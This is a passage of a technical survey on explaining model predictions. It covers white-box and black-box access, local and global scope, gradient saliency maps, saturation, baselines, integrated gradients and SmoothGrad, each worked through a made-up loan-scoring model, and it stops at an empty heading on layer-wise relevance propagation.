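# White-box and black-box explanations of model predictions: gradient-based relevance and the limits of local explanations

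## What it means to explain a prediction

Explainable machine learning tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Much of the research focuses on finding which parts of an input mattered to a single prediction. Some methods look inside the model, while others only feed it inputs and record the outputs.

Interest in explaining predictions comes largely from automated decisions about people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from systems that help decide who receives a loan, a graduate place or a job interview, and note that many have argued for a right to an explanation in such cases. For credit scoring, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, cite a study of 500,000 records in which the scores from three large American credit bureaus differed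 by at least fifty points for 29% of consumers. A person with the lowest of three such scores might want to know the reason, which can't be learned from the score alone.

### Models, scores and relevance

For the purpose of explanation, a trained model is a function that takes a list of features (input variables such as an income, a pixel or a word token) and returns a number, the score. A learning algorithm produces the function from a table of past cases with known outcomes, so nobody has written down its rules, and people may not know what they are. A classifier with several classes returns one number per class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, pick one class and explain its logit, the raw value before the model converts it into a probability.

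A made-up loan model is small enough to check by hand. It has three features: income, debt and distance to the nearest branch, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its formula is

score = (2·income − debt, held between 0 and 1) − 10·max(0, distance − 0.9)

Applicant A has income 0.6, debt 0.4 and distance 0.2. The first part of the formula gives 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the second part gives 0, so A scores 0.8. Applicant B has income 0.9, debt 0.2 and distance 0.2. The first part gives 1.6, the cap reduces it to 1, and B scores 1.

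The second part of the formula is a penalty on distance. It is zero up to a distance of 0.9, and beyond that it lowers the score by 0.1 for every additional 0.01. If A lived at distance 0.95, the score would be 0.3, and at distance 1 it would be −0.2. Both applicants live much closer than 0.9, so a model without the penalty would give them the same scores as this one, and the penalty can't be detected from these two predictions. Real models can learn rules like this from their data without anybody noticing.

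A relevance score is the number that an explanation method gives to one feature for one prediction. Explaining A's 0.8 this way takes three numbers, one each for income, debt and distance. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists "attribution", "relevance" and "contribution" as names for the same thing. An image has one number per pixel, and researchers usually show these numbers as a saliency map, a picture in which red might mark the pixels that raised the model's score and blue the ones that lowered it.

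How important income was to applicant B's score depends on how much we change it. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 changes nothing, because 1.6 − 0.2 is still well above the cap, but lowering it to zero reduces B's score to zero. An explanation method has to define which of these effects, or what mixture of them, its number measures, and readers can easily take the number to mean more than that.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, think this problem affects most of the field. They treat an explanation as a statistic: a few numbers that summarise a complicated function, much as a mean summarises a dataset. A statistic is useful only if it answers a clear question. Some explanations do, such as counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Relevance scores are all meant to identify the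 "important" features, but different methods often disagree widely about the same prediction, so they cannot all define importance in the same way. Sarpong and Commey reach a compatible view from the mathematics, arguing that every such method depends on choices about what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent. Both views imply that a relevance score means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

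### What the explainer may see

Explanation methods differ in how much access to the model they need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the standard terms for AI systems, which come from security and software testing. With black-box access, a person can choose inputs, run the system on them (each run is a query) and study the outputs. White-box access includes everything inside the model: the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer) and the gradients (how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to some activations but not the weights.

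Explanation methods are named for the access they require. A white-box method needs the model's internals, while a black-box method needs only queries. Somebody with full access can use both kinds. Developers often keep weights private for commercial or safety reasons, as OpenAI does with GPT-4 (Carpentries Incubator, *Explainability methods overview*, 2024), so outsiders can use only black-box methods. In the loan example, somebody with white-box access has the formula, while somebody with black-box access can only enter incomes, debts and distances and read the scores.

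"Black box" also has another meaning, and the two are often confused. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term to any function that is too complicated for a human to comprehend or is proprietary. Only the proprietary kind concerns access. A large neural network whose weights anyone can download is a black box in the sense that people can't comprehend it, but it is fully open to white-box methods. The loan model's formula fits on one line, yet the model is a black box to an applicant who receives only a score. "White-box" is ambiguous too. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk on predicting deaths from pneumonia, uses it for a model that people can read. "Opaque" and "readable" are better words for whether people can understand a model, because they leave "black-box"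 and "white-box" to describe access.

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

A developer can avoid the need for a separate explanation by training a model that people can read directly. One option is a short list of if-then rules. Another is a generalised additive model, which computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds the contributions up, so a person can plot each one.

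The pneumonia work is the best-known argument for doing this. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) recounts how researchers fitted an additive model, with some pairwise interactions, to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real in the data because patients with asthma had received aggressive care, which worked. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given these patients lower priority. The researchers could see the rule because the model was readable, and according to the talk it was as accurate as the best neural networks they had trained on the same data years before. The case also shows that explaining a model is different from explaining the world, since asthma did lower the predicted risk but that fact would have been a terrible guide to treatment.

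Rudin wants developers of high-stakes systems to stop explaining opaque models, partly because the explanations can't be completely faithful. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. She argues that a perfect imitation could replace the original, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong.

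Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can use race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use it. (ProPublica also found, as Guidotti and colleagues report, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. That finding concerns outcomes and does not depend on which features COMPAS uses.) The linear model may therefore have lacked what is usually called faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, whether or not people find it plausible.

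The fidelity argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model. A gradient is an exact property of the model itself at one point, but it omits a lot. Rudin separately criticizes explanations for what they omit. She shows a photograph of a dog for which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such a map may correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, but it doesn't show how the network uses them.

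How much accuracy a readable model gives up depends on the data. Rudin reports that on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds most algorithms about equally accurate on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many features acting together. A lender with a table of incomes and debts should therefore take the readable option seriously. Readable models are harder to use for images and text because, as Guidotti and colleagues observe, developers cannot apply the familiar ones directly. They also don't help someone who has to deal with an opaque model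 that is already in use.

### One prediction or the whole model

The other distinction is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. A local explanation describes the behaviour at or around one input, while a global explanation covers all the inputs the model may receive. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both as simple models that imitate the complex one with low error. For a local explanation, the error must be low within a ball of some radius around the input. For a global explanation, it must be low over the entire region of inputs on which people intend to use the model.

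Within a ball of radius 0.05 around applicant A, the loan model equals 2·income − debt, so that expression is a perfect local explanation even though it leaves out distance. It is a poor global explanation because it gives B a score of 1.6 instead of 1, and gives somebody with A's finances at distance 1 a score of 0.8 instead of −0.2. Whether a global explanation has to include the distance penalty depends on the region it covers. If every customer lives within 0.9 of a branch, the penalty can be left out without causing any error. If the lender then closes some branches, the same explanation becomes false for the customers who now live further away, although the model has not changed.

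Local explanations can also reveal things that a summary of the whole model hides. When Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues wrote *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), most methods ranked features once for an entire dataset, which they called an "ensemble view". They trained a classifier to recognise points inside a right-angled triangle. Averaged over the whole dataset, the two coordinates matter equally. Near the long side both matter, but along either short side the classification depends almost entirely on one of them.

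*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats access and scope as separate properties, and there are methods for every combination. People often confuse the two, as if access to a model's internals were enough to understand the whole model and queries could only explain single predictions.

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Gradients: slopes of the score at one input | Feature visualization: inputs that strongly activate one part of a network |
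| Black-box | LIME: a linear model fitted to queries near one input | TREPAN: a decision tree that imitates the whole model |

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, measure local and global explanations with nearly the same formula. For a small set of features, they consider the probability that a given loan applicant and a random applicant who matches on those features receive the same decision. This probability measures how good the set is as a local explanation for the given applicant, and its average over all applicants measures how good the set is as a global explanation. In their example, a lender rejects someone whose income is below the model's threshold. Income alone explains that rejection, because almost anyone with the same income would also be rejected. But income alone may be a poor global explanation, and both income and debt-to-income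 ratio may be needed to sort applicants into groups that the model treats consistently.

Their method finds nearly the best global set using only queries to the model. The global problem is not always harder than the local one. In the setting they study, where features vary independently and take a limited number of values, their method can efficiently find a good global set as long as the set is small, while finding the best local set for a neural network is intractable.

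Günther and colleagues propose a demanding test for a local explanation, which is whether it lets its recipient rule out any model behavior on other inputs that the prediction alone had not already ruled out. Applicant A might learn, correctly, that income raised the score, that debt lowered it, and that moving slightly nearer to or further from the branch would make no difference. A would still know nothing about the penalty at 0.9. For the loan model, as for any other, which features mattered to a particular prediction is a separate question from what else the model has learned.

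## The gradient as a measure of relevance

A direct way to find out how much a feature matters to a prediction is to change it slightly and see how far the score moves. If applicant A's income rises from 0.6 to 0.61, the loan score rises from 0.8 to 0.82. The score moves twice as far as the income, so its slope with respect to income is 2. Mathematicians call this slope a partial derivative. For a model f and a feature xᵢ, it is the value that

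[f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x)] / h

approaches as the step h shrinks to zero and every other feature stays fixed.

The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per feature. For A it is (2, −1, 0), in the order income, debt, distance. The sign of each slope shows whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases, and the size shows how fast. A small increase in debt lowers A's score half as much as an equal increase in income raises it, and a small change in distance from the branch has no effect.

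### One backward pass

Somebody with only queries could estimate the slopes by nudging one feature at a time, at the price of one extra query per feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so this gets slow. White-box access offers a much cheaper route through the chain rule. If the score depends on v, and v depends on u, then the slope of the score with respect to u is the slope of the score with respect to v times the slope of v with respect to u. (Where a quantity affects the score by several routes, the slopes along the routes add up.)

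To apply the rule, a program splits the model into small steps whose slopes are obvious. It runs the model as usual to fill the second column of the table below from top to bottom, then fills the third column from bottom to top.

| Quantity | Value for A | Slope of the score |
|---|---|---|
| income | 0.6 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| debt | 0.4 | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| distance | 0.2 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| u = 2·income − debt | 0.8 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
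| v = u held between 0 and 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| w = distance − 0.9 | −0.7 | −10 × 0 = 0 |
| p = max(0, w) | 0 | −10 |
| score = v − 10·p | 0.8 | 1 |

The penalty drops out at w because the function max(0, w) has a slope of 0 wherever w is negative, and multiplying the −10 by 0 gives 0. Many neural networks contain huge numbers of these functions, called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves the slope passing through it unchanged when its input is positive and multiplies it by 0 when its input is negative.

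This procedure is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which deep learning researchers call backpropagation. They normally use it in training to find slopes with respect to the weights. To explain a prediction, we hold the weights fixed and continue the calculation back to the inputs. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the whole gradient of one output takes less than six times as much computation as the output itself, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the usual figure at four to five times. The bound doesn't grow with the number of inputs, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the "cheap gradient principle". The main drawback is memory, because the program has to store the intermediate values from the forward run or compute them again.

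### From explanation vectors to saliency maps

Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient to explain any classifier's individual decisions. For two classes, their "explanation vector" is the gradient of the probability of the positive class. For several classes, it is the gradient of the probability that the assigned label is wrong, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the assigned class less likely.

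In their largest study, they trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a substance causes mutations in DNA, describing each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. The classifier produced a smooth probability, so they could calculate its gradient exactly for 4,512 test compounds and rank the substructures by average gradient. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations. Nine of these ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the tenth was too rare in the data for the model to learn. Five substructures known to counteract toxicity had a mean rank of 138, almost at the bottom. The gradients thus showed that the model had learned these effects from the data, without being given them.

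The gradients of individual compounds showed that the model treated steroids differently, which the averages had hidden. Epoxides, one of the harmful groups, had positive gradients in almost all the ordinary compounds that contained them, but slightly negative gradients in almost all the steroids that did. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides.

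Readers of the chemistry study can also make an assumption about the gradient without noticing. The features are counts, and a chemist can add only whole epoxide groups to a molecule. Reading the slope as the effect of adding one group assumes that the slope stays about the same over that whole step.

Some classifiers have no usable gradient. In a smaller study, Baehrens and colleagues classified 150 iris flowers by the length and width of their petals and sepals, separating the species *versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*. Their classifier gave each flower the majority label among the four most similar training flowers, so its output stays constant and then jumps. They therefore built a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier. It places a bell-shaped curve on every training flower, and the probability it gives a class at any point is that class's share of the total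 height of the curves there. This probability has a slope everywhere, and the researchers tuned the width of the curves to match the classifier as closely as possible. The surrogate's gradients showed that flowers were classified as not *versicolor* for different reasons, *setosa* because its petals are smaller and *virginica* because its petals are larger.

Rudin's worry about imitations also applies to the surrogate, whose gradients can become more informative as it becomes less faithful to the classifier. On another test problem, narrow curves reproduced the classifier most accurately but gave zero gradients in the interior of each class, because the classifier is flat there. Wider curves gave arrows that pointed towards the other class, which the researchers thought more useful in practice. When the curves were too wide, some of the arrows pointed the wrong way.

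Backpropagation applies directly to image networks, so they don't need an imitation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where each pixel has a fixed weight and a large weight means an important pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near one image, and that function's weights are the gradient. The researchers computed the gradient of one class's logit, took the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels, and displayed the results as a saliency map. They interpreted the bright pixels as those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". Taking absolute values discards the signs, so the map can't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

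To test whether the maps were related to the objects, the team entered them in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects in photographs. The network had been trained only on image labels, without boxes. Its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for the same team's entry the year before, which had been trained on boxes. This suggests that the bright pixels tend to lie on the object. The maps did not produce the boxes alone, though, because a separate program took the brightest 5% of pixels as a starting point and spread the region outwards by colour.

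### What a slope leaves out

A gradient describes how the score would change, not how it came about. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that detects cars. Its gradient shows "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not what makes it a car. A common variant uses the square of each slope as the relevance score. For applicant A this gives (4, 1, 0), which adds up to 5, the squared length of the gradient, and the score of 0.8 can't be recovered from these numbers.

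One remedy is to multiply each slope by the feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, reported that this substantially improved saliency maps, and explained the product as a first-order estimate of what would happen if the input were set to zero. The method goes by the name gradient × input. For A it gives

(2 × 0.6, −1 × 0.4, 0 × 0.2) = (1.2, −0.4, 0)

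and these do add up to 0.8. An applicant with zeros everywhere would score 0, so the relevance scores account for the whole difference between A and that baseline, the reference input. This property is called completeness. Montavon and colleagues give a condition under which it always holds. The model must consist of linear pieces, and multiplying every feature by the same positive number must multiply the score by that number too. ReLU networks satisfy this if they have no biases, the constants that a network adds inside its units. The loan model satisfies it on the way from zero to A but not everywhere, because of the cap and the 0.9 threshold.

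Even for A, the separate numbers are less reliable than their sum. If A's income fell to zero, the first part of the formula would be −0.4, which the floor would raise to 0, so the score would drop by 0.8 instead of 1.2. If A's debt fell to zero, the cap would limit the gain to 0.2 instead of 0.4. The sum is correct because scaling all the features down together never reaches the floor or the cap.

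Another problem with the raw gradient is that it depends on each feature's units. Suppose the lender records income in pounds instead of in units of £100,000. The slope for income becomes 0.00002 per pound, and debt now looks 50,000 times as important as income, although every applicant still gets the same score. Image researchers rarely have to think about this because pixels share one scale. In their chemistry and iris studies, Baehrens and colleagues normalised the features first, so each slope was per standard deviation. Gradient × input is not affected by a change of scale, since 0.00002 × 60,000 is still 1.2.

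The relevance scores depend on where zero lies. If the average applicant has income 0.5, debt 0.3 and distance 0.4, and the lender subtracts these averages before running an equivalent model, A's relevance scores become (0.2, −0.1, 0). They now explain why A scores 0.1 more than the average applicant. Both sets of relevance scores are correct, but they explain different comparisons, and a routine step of data preparation determines which comparison the user gets. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient implementations use the all-zeros baseline, so a user may be relying on a baseline without having chosen one.

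The gradient and its product with the input can give very different scores. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares them on a network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a toy model of the atmosphere. The solutions of its three equations circle one of two lobes and switch between them unpredictably. Near the crossing point between the lobes, a small change in the first two variables can send the forecast to the other lobe, and the gradients are largest there. But both variables are close to zero at that point, so gradient × input gives them almost no relevance. Over 500 sampled states, the signed scores of the two methods were close to uncorrelated. The paper also uses the known governing equations to derive reference scores for each method. Each method's scores grouped with its own reference, which supports treating the methods as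 measures of two different things. Weather forecasters have long used the gradient, under the name adjoint sensitivity, to find out which errors in today's measurements would most affect tomorrow's forecast, and it is the right measure for that purpose.

### Flat regions

Applicant B is well into the range where the score is capped, so B's gradient and gradient × input are both (0, 0, 0), even though B would score 0 without the income. The zeros are accurate as slopes, since B's income could fall by a third, to 0.6, before the score began to drop, but they don't explain why B got the loan.

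Researchers call this saturation. A black-box method that removes one feature at a time would detect B's income, but it can fail in other cases. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives an example in which two inputs both equal 1 and the output stops rising once their sum reaches 1. Either input alone is enough to reach the maximum output, so removing one changes nothing, and the gradient is also zero.

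Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed the problem at the centre of a cluster, where the probability of the class peaks and the slope is therefore zero. They suggested looking at second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes and can identify the direction in which the probability falls fastest. This works on a rounded peak but doesn't help B, who is on a plateau where the second derivatives are also zero.

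Real networks have such plateaus. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black to normal brightness and recorded an image classifier's output along the way. The output levelled off before full brightness for every photograph, and at about 20% for most. The logits levelled off too, so the conversion to probabilities couldn't be the whole cause. The researchers suspect that training produces the plateaus, because a network that has learned a feature well ends up far from the point where its answer would change.

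One of the researchers' photographs shows a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997. The gradient correctly showed where a tiny change would have the most effect, but the probability was almost flat around this image, so all such effects were tiny and their ranking was a poor guide to what the network needed to recognise the camera. To fix this, the same researchers proposed integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along the path from a black image to the real one.

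Saturation can also hide one of two features that a prediction requires. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA to detect sequences containing both the pattern GATA and the pattern CAGATG. In the sequence they display, gradient × input missed GATA, while a method that compares each unit's activation with a reference value found both patterns.

Decision trees are an extreme case. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, such as whether income is below 0.59, and returns the value stored at the end of the branch it reaches. Tree ensembles add up or average the outputs of many trees, and *TREX* (2020) describes them as non-differentiable. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that an ensemble is constant within each of a number of regions, whatever algorithm builds it. The gradient is zero inside every region and doesn't exist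 at the boundaries. A tree that rejects everyone with an income below 0.59 would give applicant A, at 0.6, a slope of zero for income, even though a small pay cut would get A rejected. Gradient boosting, a common way to build these ensembles, uses gradients in training but doesn't provide gradients with respect to the inputs. For trees, an explainer has to use a surrogate, as Baehrens and colleagues did, or a method that doesn't rely on slopes.

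### Logits and probabilities

With a classifier, the explainer also has to decide which output to differentiate. A network with several classes converts its logits, written z here, into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class c) = e^z(c) / (sum of e^z over all classes)

Suppose a lender's network has two classes, approve and reject. Near applicant A, let the approve logit be 2·income − debt and the reject logit be 0. A's logits are 0.8 and 0, so the probability of approval is 0.69. The gradient of the approve logit with respect to income, debt and distance is (2, −1, 0). Adding 5·distance to both logits changes them to 1.8 and 1, since A's distance is 0.2. The probability of approval is still 0.69, because the factor e^(5·distance) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The same is true for every other applicant. But the gradient of the approve logit is now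 (2, −1, 5), so distance appears to be the most important feature even though it doesn't affect the model's predictions.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state this in general form. Adding any function g of the input to every logit adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities and their gradients unchanged. Standard classifier training does not constrain g, because the training objective depends only on the probabilities. They conclude that a single logit's gradient is meaningless on its own. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks that behave identically around an input but have completely different saliency maps.

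Simonyan and colleagues had a reason for choosing logits. In a related experiment, they generated artificial images that maximised the output for one class. A program can raise a class's probability just by suppressing its rivals, and they wanted images that showed the class itself. The slope of a probability does depend on the rivals:

slope of p(c) = p(c) × (slope of z(c) − average slope of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities)

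The subtraction removes g and anything that supports every class equally, which is what somebody asking "why this class and not another?" would want. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from gradients inside an image network. The heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes.

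Probabilities, however, saturate, so their gradients shrink as a prediction nears certainty. In the two-class example, the formula reduces to p × (1 − p) times the difference between the logits' slopes. A's gradient is about (0.43, −0.21, 0), but for an applicant whose approval was 99.9% certain, the multiplier would be about 0.001. Lerma and Lucas therefore accept logits for methods that are prone to vanishing gradients, though they recommend probabilities in general. For a network's last layer, Shrikumar and colleagues avoid both problems by subtracting the average weight across classes and then explaining the logit. In the example this gives (1, −0.5, 0), regardless of any function added to both logits. Experiments haven't settled whether probabilities or logits are the better choice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports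 that the results of gradient methods fluctuated considerably between the two outputs, although logits were better at locating the relevant region.

Switching to probabilities does not by itself make a gradient trustworthy either. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to any function can change its slopes drastically. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·distance) to the loan score would change the score by at most 0.001, but a slope for distance that used to be zero could become anything between −10 and 10.

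Logit gradients usually highlight the object in the picture, which is odd given how little training constrains them. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits of an ordinary network also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this hidden model. They tested the idea by training versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that improved the hidden model, and another had a term that made it worse. They then took the pixels that had the smallest gradients, set them to the image's average value, and checked how well each network still classified the pictures. The improved version did better than the ordinary network, and the worsened version did worst.

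That comparison could simply mean that the improved network copes better with damaged images, so the researchers used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from images given to the ordinary network. The improved network's gradients were better than the ordinary network's own at identifying pixels the ordinary network could do without. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a logit gradient shows how its own model decides. The researchers advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients where possible.

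## Integrated gradients, smoothing and layer-by-layer rules

Applicant B's gradient is zero because B is well past the point where the score reaches its cap. Integrated gradients solves this problem by collecting slopes all the way from a baseline to the applicant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the relevance of feature i, for an input x and a baseline x′, as

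relevance of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [slope of f with respect to xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is how far the feature moves.

With an all-zero baseline, the points on the line are scaled-down copies of B. At fraction α, 2·income − debt equals 1.8α − 0.2α = 1.6α, which reaches the cap of 1 at α = 0.625. The gradient is (2, −1, 0) up to there and (0, 0, 0) afterwards, so the average slopes are 1.25 for income, −0.625 for debt and 0 for distance. B's relevance scores are

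(0.9 × 1.25, 0.2 × (−0.625), 0.2 × 0) = (1.125, −0.125, 0)

They add up to 1, which is B's score minus the baseline's score of 0.

Integrated gradients has this completeness property for any baseline. To see why, let g(α) be the score at fraction α of the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum, over all features i, of the score's slope with respect to feature i times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Integrating the slope of g from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the input's score minus the baseline's. Integrating each term of the sum gives that feature's relevance score, so the relevance scores add up to the same difference.

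A corner in the model, like the one at B's cap, doesn't affect the result if the line only crosses it, because a single point adds nothing to an integral. But *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that networks with ReLU and max functions need not have a gradient everywhere on the path. For example, if a model returns the larger of income and debt, and an applicant's income and debt are equal, the whole line from zero lies on the corner and the formula is undefined.

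In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line, and each point requires one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness lets users check the calculation. With ten points for B, six lie below the cap, and the result is (1.08, −0.12, 0). The total is 0.96 instead of 1, so the user needs more points. A correct total doesn't make the separate numbers a reliable guide to what would happen if a feature changed, as a theorem about complete methods shows.

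Integrated gradients has revealed faults in neural networks. In a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a protein, several atoms received identical relevance despite having different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In another network that sorted questions by answer type, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

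### The choice of baseline and path

Applicant A's relevance scores from the all-zero baseline are (1.2, −0.4, 0), the same as gradient × input, because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to A. If the baseline is instead a person with income 0.3, debt 0.4 and distance 0.2, who scores 0.2, A's relevance scores become (0.6, 0, 0), because only income differs. The relevance of debt changes from −0.4 to 0 although A's debt is the same. As with gradient × input, the two sets of scores explain different comparisons.

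A feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero relevance. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives no relevance to a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) raise this example in *SmoothGrad* against multiplying gradients by pixel values, and it applies to integrated gradients for the same reason.

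Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. It needs both properties because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and relevance scores computed from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope. They use a black image as the baseline for pictures. A neutral baseline is harder to choose for a table of applicants, since setting every value to zero describes a person with no income, no debt and no distance to the branch, who isn't a neutral case. Sarpong and Commey list the average input and a random sample of training inputs among the alternatives.

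The attributions also depend on the path. Suppose we raise B's features from zero one at a time. If debt goes first, the score doesn't change because the floor holds it at 0. It doesn't change if debt goes last either, because income has already taken the score past the cap. Both orders give (1, 0, 0), whereas the straight line gives debt −0.125, although all of these results are complete.

The argument for the straight line is symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal relevance to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes a different path, notes that other paths satisfy the remaining axioms and may violate only this one. Averaging over all orders of changing the features one at a time is also symmetric, but it can give a different result from the straight line. For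 a model that returns the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the smaller feature, while the average over orders splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

For images, the straight-line path often produces speckled maps. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the path adding fine texture at the same rate as large shapes, since networks are sensitive to fine texture and can have erratic gradients there. Their path uses a matrix decomposition to separate the difference between baseline and image into components, and adds the largest first. This gives cleaner maps with little extra computation. They note that the mathematical argument for this order doesn't guarantee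 that the result is faithful, which only experiments can test.

### SmoothGrad

Slopes can also change wildly between inputs that look the same. Smilkov and colleagues altered a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and followed the slopes for one pixel. The network classified every version correctly, but the pixel's slopes swung widely, even relative to the largest slope in the image. The researchers suspected that such fluctuations cause much of the speckle in saliency maps. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to n copies of the input and averages the gradients:

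SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [gradient at x + noise₁ + … + gradient at x + noiseₙ]

SmoothGrad produced the best maps when the noise added to the image had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values. Averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps, so the method takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

As long as SmoothGrad keeps the signs of the gradients it averages, it estimates the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at x is the average of the original score over all noisy versions of x. If x moves by a small step, every noisy version moves by the same step, so the slope of the smoothed score is the average of the slopes at the noisy versions. This argument requires a score without jumps. A decision tree has zero slope at almost every noisy version, so SmoothGrad returns zero even where the smoothed tree is steep.

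Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the connection. In the loan model with the tiny ripple in distance, the ripple's slopes range from −10 to 10 and average to almost zero over the noisy copies. Their absolute values average about 6.4, more than three times the slope for income, although the ripple hardly affects any score. Absolute values are popular for photographs. Smilkov and colleagues found that they gave clearer relevance maps there, possibly because an object can be either darker or lighter than its background.

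*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports other researchers' conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. If the model's score is continuous, this is true of the version that uses absolute values, but not of the signed version.

Smoothing does little to fix saturation. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, SmoothGrad gives A about (1.63, −0.81, 0), because roughly a fifth of the noisy copies land above the cap. B gets about (0.007, −0.004, 0), because almost all of its copies stay above the cap. The distance penalty is seven standard deviations away from both applicants, so it affects neither result. To deal with both problems, users can average integrated gradients over noisy copies.

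In the original paper, the researchers judged the maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of plain or integrated gradients, but they said that nobody knew the correct map to compare with. A more coherent map may also be less faithful to the model. The smoothed model is a surrogate, much like the bell-shaped curves that Baehrens and colleagues fitted to their flower classifier, and it resembles the original less as more noise is added.

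### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

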